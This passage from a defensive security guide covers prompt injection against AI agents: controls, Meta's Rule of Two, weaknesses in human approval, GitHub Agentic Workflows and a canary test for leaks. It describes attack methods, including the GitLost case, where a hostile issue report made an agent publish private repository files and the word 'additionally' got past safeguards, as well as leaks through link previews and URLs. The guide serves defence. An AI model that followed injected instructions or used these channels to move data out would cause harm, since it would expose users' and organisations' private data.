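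## Comparing and combining the three controls

Hiding secrets, limiting who can start the agent, and limiting where it can connect each stop some attacks and miss others. The table compares them on five attacks, for a setup where the operator has moved passwords and keys out of the agent's reach but still lets the agent read some private data, such as a team's project notes.

| Attack | Hiding secrets | Limiting who can start it | Limiting hosts |
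|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger messages the agent and asks for private data | Reduced: the agent can reveal the notes but not the keys | Stopped: the agent ignores the stranger | Unaffected: the answer leaves through the chat service |
| A trusted user opens a hostile page on an unknown site | Reduced: the page can get the notes but not the keys | Slightly reduced: fewer users open fewer pages | Stopped: the agent can't open the page |
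| A hostile post sits on a permitted site | Reduced, as above | Slightly reduced, as above | Reduced: the agent can't contact the attacker's server, but the permitted site may pass data on |
| A hijacked agent misuses a logged-in account | Stopped if the agent has no logins, reduced if a proxy logs in for it | Slightly reduced, as above | Reduced: accounts on unlisted sites are out of reach |
| A chat app previews a link that contains private data | Reduced: the link can contain the notes but not the keys | Slightly reduced, as above | Unaffected: the chat service makes the request |

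None of the three controls fully stops a leak through a link preview, so the operator has to turn previews off separately. Hiding keys rarely stops an attack completely, but it limits the damage in every row and blocks few tasks, so it is a good place to start for an agent with a single user. For an agent that several people can message, OpenClaw's advice to begin with the sender list makes more sense.

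### What each control depends on

| Control | What has to be true | Tasks lost | Upkeep | Would anyone notice a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding keys | No readable copy remains, and each key goes only to its own service | Few | Replacing keys and searching for stray copies | Rarely, unless someone checks how the key is being used |
| Keeping private data away from web pages | No memory, tool or chat channel connects the two | Tasks that need both | Running two agents | Rarely |
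| Limiting who can start it | The software identifies senders correctly, and permitted users don't pass on hostile text | Requests from outsiders | Updating the list as people join and leave | Often for a direct request in a shared chat, rarely for a hostile page |
| Limiting hosts | Every connection goes through the list, and no permitted host passes data to an attacker | Open-ended research | Adding hosts as sites change | Quickly if the list is too strict, rarely if it is too loose |

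Users complain when a control is too strict because pages won't load, but when it is too loose, everything appears to work. This is why an empty list that blocked nothing in Claude Code could easily escape notice.

The protection a host list gives is especially easy to overestimate. GitHub warns that the firewall for its Copilot coding agent doesn't cover tool servers or the steps that prepare the agent's environment.

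Ready-made lists reduce the upkeep but may permit more than the agent needs. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes three levels for NemoClaw, which runs agents in a sandbox. The strictest permits only the model and the agent's core tools. The default adds software registries and, for some agents, web search. The most open adds chat services and Outlook. Operators can limit each service to read requests, but a read request can still carry data out in its URL. A tighter list takes work to build, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration.

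Hiding a key doesn't limit what a hijacked agent can do with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

All the controls can also fail together if a hijacked agent can change their settings. OpenClaw treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator, and one of its built-in tools can make lasting changes to that configuration. The tool blocks most changes that an agent requests, but OpenClaw still recommends denying the tool to any agent that handles untrusted content. Ideally, the settings, proxy and logs should be on a machine or under an account that the agent can't write to.

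### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to decide which combinations of abilities are too dangerous. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, at minimum through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

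The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more kinds of harm. "Change state" includes deleting a project or making a payment, neither of which has to leak any data. Meta gives three examples of how to apply it:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How the operator restricts the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A and B | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't open URLs it has composed itself |
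| Research assistant that browses any site and fills in forms | A and C | The browser has no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request |
| Coding agent with access to a company's live systems | B and C | Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it |

In these examples, the operator restricts the third property but does not remove it. The travel assistant still sends requests to websites, and its choice between existing URLs can reveal data, as ZombieAgent showed.

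Applied to the five attacks, the rule correctly flags an agent that reads the team's notes, opens any page and contacts any host. It also handles the misused account well, because using a logged-in account counts as both B and C.

Permitting only a few well-known hosts doesn't necessarily remove A or C, even if the sites are reputable and the attacker's server isn't listed. If one of the permitted sites publishes customer reviews, strangers can write text that the agent reads, and the agent may be able to post the notes there. The link preview is also easy to miss, because a message to the team's own channel hardly seems like external communication. For A, the operator should therefore ask who can write what the agent reads, and for C, who can see or be affected by what it does.

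An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. In Meta's example, it browses the web without private data, then permanently turns off communication before it opens internal systems. Communication has to be turned off first, and stay off until the browsing context is gone, because that context may still contain injected instructions.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to other security measures. It doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

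### How well human approval works

People who approve an agent's actions tend to stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people approve them without reading.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the results to support making automatic approval the default, and the test covered coding rather than browsing. Even so, human approval that misses more than four in five dangerous commands is a weak last defence.

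*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among reviewers of code written by agents, who approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Some of this may be reasonable, because the reviewers had seen the agents do good work, but the paper argues that the drop in effort is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

Many users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

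By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the operator's machine without asking for approval, so anyone who relies on approval has to turn it on.

Asking users for approval less often should help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and takes this as a sign that users read plans carefully, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. The user approves the plan before the agent opens the hostile page, so approval protects against injection only if the software then refuses any step outside the plan.

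The request also has to show what data the browsing agent would send and which host or account would receive it. Sometimes it has to include earlier actions too, because reading the notes and posting a link may each look harmless but together leak the notes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen for such cases that links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

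*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve. An employee waiting for the agent's answer does benefit, and so has a reason to click "Allow". Operators can also measure whether approval works by inserting proposals that are wrong but harmless, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes. The software blocks these proposals even if the reviewer approves them. If reviewers rarely catch them, the agent has less supervision than its operator thinks.

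Approval is best reserved for rare actions with serious consequences, such as emailing a new recipient. If an agent would need approval dozens of times a day, the operator should remove one of Meta's three properties instead.

### All three controls in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines all three controls in one product. It lets an AI agent do routine work on a software project, such as sorting reported problems or updating documentation, and can fetch web pages from permitted hosts. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and its other documentation describe roughly the following sequence when someone reports a problem:

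1. The software checks who started the run. By default, they need permission to edit the project, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. Scheduled runs skip this check.
2. It cleans the text of the report and replaces links to unlisted hosts with "(redacted)".
3. The agent starts in a container with read-only access to the project. The key for its language model is in a separate proxy, and the credentials for its tools are in a separate gateway.
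4. The agent's web traffic goes through a firewall that permits only listed hosts. The default list covers basic infrastructure, such as servers for software packages.
5. If the agent wants to post a comment or propose a change, it can only save a draft.
6. After the agent has stopped, software checks the type and number of drafts and removes secrets. A second AI agent, which can't write to the project, looks for leaks and malicious code.
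7. A separate job with permission to write publishes the drafts that pass.

This is a strong design because the agent never holds the keys it uses and can't publish anything itself. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) also describes logs at each boundary, so an operator can see which hosts the agent contacted and which tools it called.

GitHub also uses an integrity filter to remove text by people below a chosen level of trust before it reaches the model. In public projects, the filter by default admits text by the project's owners, members and collaborators, along with material the project has already accepted. Maintainers can label a stranger's report to let it through. In private projects, the filter is off by default.

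Operators still need to check how each control is configured. GitHub's *Network Permissions* explains that listing a domain also permits all its subdomains, so every entry carries the risks of a wildcard. According to GitHub's *Frontmatter*, the software keeps secrets it recognises out of the agent's environment variables, and operators can list others it might miss. GitHub's *Triggers* describes a setting for sensitive work that requires a person to approve a run before it starts.

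In July 2026, the security research group Noma Labs showed that an agent built with this product could still leak private data. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the attack, named GitLost. Whenever someone assigned a reported problem, the agent read the report and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's private projects, so an attacker could obtain data from them just by submitting a report and waiting for someone to assign it.

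SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* says the report looked like a plausible request from the company's sales leadership. The agent fetched files from public and private projects and published their contents. GitHub's safeguards resisted some versions of the request, but adding the word "additionally" bypassed them.

In GitLost, the agent could read the private files by design and had permission to write the GitHub comment that carried the data out, so the attack needed neither a stolen key nor an unlisted host. Even though a stranger wrote the report, a check on who started the run would probably have approved the person who assigned it. Neither InfoQ nor SecurityWeek reports whether the integrity filter was on.

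This agent would have failed the Rule of Two, because it read strangers' text, had access to private files and could post in public. The simplest fix is to let an agent that answers public reports access only the public project. It could no longer use private files in its answers, but those answers are public anyway.

### Recommended combinations

| Agent | Who can start it | What it can read | Where it can connect |
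|---|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Its owner | The owner's email and files, but no passwords or keys | The owner's email and calendar services and a few chosen sites |
| Shared team bot | Listed employees | The team's working notes, but no personal accounts | Exact hosts for regular tasks |
| Public-facing bot | Anyone | Public material and, if needed, the user's own record | Only its model, its chat service and its own tools |
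| Open-web research agent | Anyone the operator is willing to pay for | The question and public pages | The public web, but no internal addresses |

A personal assistant that handles email reads strangers' text and private data all day, so its operator should restrict what it can send. The assistant could be allowed to write freely to existing contacts but required to get the owner's approval for a new address. Most people write to few new addresses in a day, so they may read each request before approving it. Existing contacts still carry some risk because an attacker may have taken over one of their accounts. The owner should use a separate research agent for general browsing. OpenClaw's recommended starting configuration gives an agent messaging tools but no file access or command shell, and the owner can add only what a task requires.

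For a shared team bot, the list of users matters more, and OpenClaw also says such a bot should handle only business tasks. Teams tend to visit the same few sites, so a short host list restricts them less than it would a researcher.

Strangers can message a public-facing bot as often as they like, so its operator should assume that one of them will eventually take control of it. The bot shouldn't be able to read anything that the person asking isn't allowed to see. If customers need to check their orders, a separate tool can return only the record of the customer logged in to the website. If the model chose the record, an attacker could use a prompt injection to get another customer's. Human approval works poorly here because an attacker can flood the reviewer with requests.

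An open-web research agent can't use a short host list, so it should have no private data, no logins and no memory of earlier tasks. Users should be told that anything in their question could leak, as Meta also recommends. "Find suppliers of recycled paper" is safer than a request that includes the team's budget and its client's name. A person should read the result before using it elsewhere, because it may contain false information or instructions meant for another agent.

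### The team assistant before and after

Under these recommendations, the team would keep its original assistant for five employees in their own channel and add a research agent for everyone else. The original assistant could still read the project notes, but it could open only the suppliers' price pages and the software manual. A separate tool would hold the tracker key and could only look up tasks in one project.

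| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor asks for the notes | The assistant posts them | The assistant ignores the contractor, and the research agent doesn't have the notes |
| An employee sends a link to a hostile page | The page can get the notes and the key | The assistant can't open the page, and the research agent has nothing private beyond the employee's question |
| A hostile review appears on a supplier's price page | The review can get the notes and the key | The assistant may follow the review, but the proxy blocks the attacker's server |
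| A hijacked assistant misuses the tracker | It can do anything the key permits | It can only look up tasks in one project |
| The assistant posts a link containing the notes | The chat service sends them to the attacker | Previews are off, and software removes links to unlisted hosts |

The hostile review can still make the assistant report a false price, and any of the five employees can still ask for all the notes and pass them on.

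The team also has to maintain two agents, and employees have to carry facts from one to the other themselves.

### A test with fake secrets

The settings may not work as expected, so the team should test them by trying to steal a canary from its own assistant. Because the assistant's replies may not reveal a leak, the test relies on network logs and needs two hosts that the team owns. The page host serves a test page, and the listening host only records requests. They should be on separate domains, because some allow-lists automatically include subdomains.

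1. Put a different canary in each place that the assistant might be able to read, such as the project notes, an environment variable and its memory. Each should be a random string that appears nowhere else, so that a leak reveals its source.
2. Add the page host to the allow-list for the duration of the test, and leave the listening host off it.
3. Open a URL on each host from an ordinary browser and confirm that the visits appear in the logs.
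4. Create a page with ordinary product information and an instruction to send the canaries to the listening host. The page should do nothing else, and nobody outside the team should be able to open it.
5. Ask the assistant to summarise the page, using a permitted employee's account. Repeat this about 30 times, each in a new session.
6. Ask the assistant directly to send a harmless word to the listening host with each of its tools, including the browser and the command shell.
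7. Search both hosts' logs, the DNS records, the proxy's log and the chat for the canaries and the harmless word. Look for pieces and encoded versions, and treat any unexpected request to the listening host as a possible leak.
8. Remove the page host from the allow-list and delete the canaries, including any copies in transcripts and memory.

The direct request in step 6 is necessary because the model may ignore the test page, in which case the listening host receives nothing even if the allow-list is broken. A model is much more likely to send a harmless word when a permitted user asks, so the direct request tests whether the software blocks the connection.

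| What the team finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| A canary or the harmless word in the listening host's log | The allow-list has a gap |
| Either one only in the DNS records for the listening host | The software blocked the connection but allowed the lookup |
| A refused request in the proxy's log | The assistant tried to connect, and the allow-list worked |
| A canary in the page host's log | A hostile page on a permitted site could receive the same data |
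| A canary in the chat | The assistant can read it and show it to anyone in the channel |
| No trace of a canary, but a refused request from step 6 | The allow-list worked for that tool, but the model may have ignored the page or been unable to read the canaries |

Even if thirty runs produce no leak, the true leak rate for that page could still be as high as about 10%, so the test is better at finding gaps in the software than at measuring how well the model resists injection.

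GitHub's product has a command that lists blocked hosts and the number of requests to each. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* suggests using this list to decide what to add to the allow-list, but someone should first check that the requests did not come from a hijacked agent.

The team should repeat the test after changing the model, adding a tool or updating the agent's software. An update can change what a setting does, as an OpenClaw update did in 2026.
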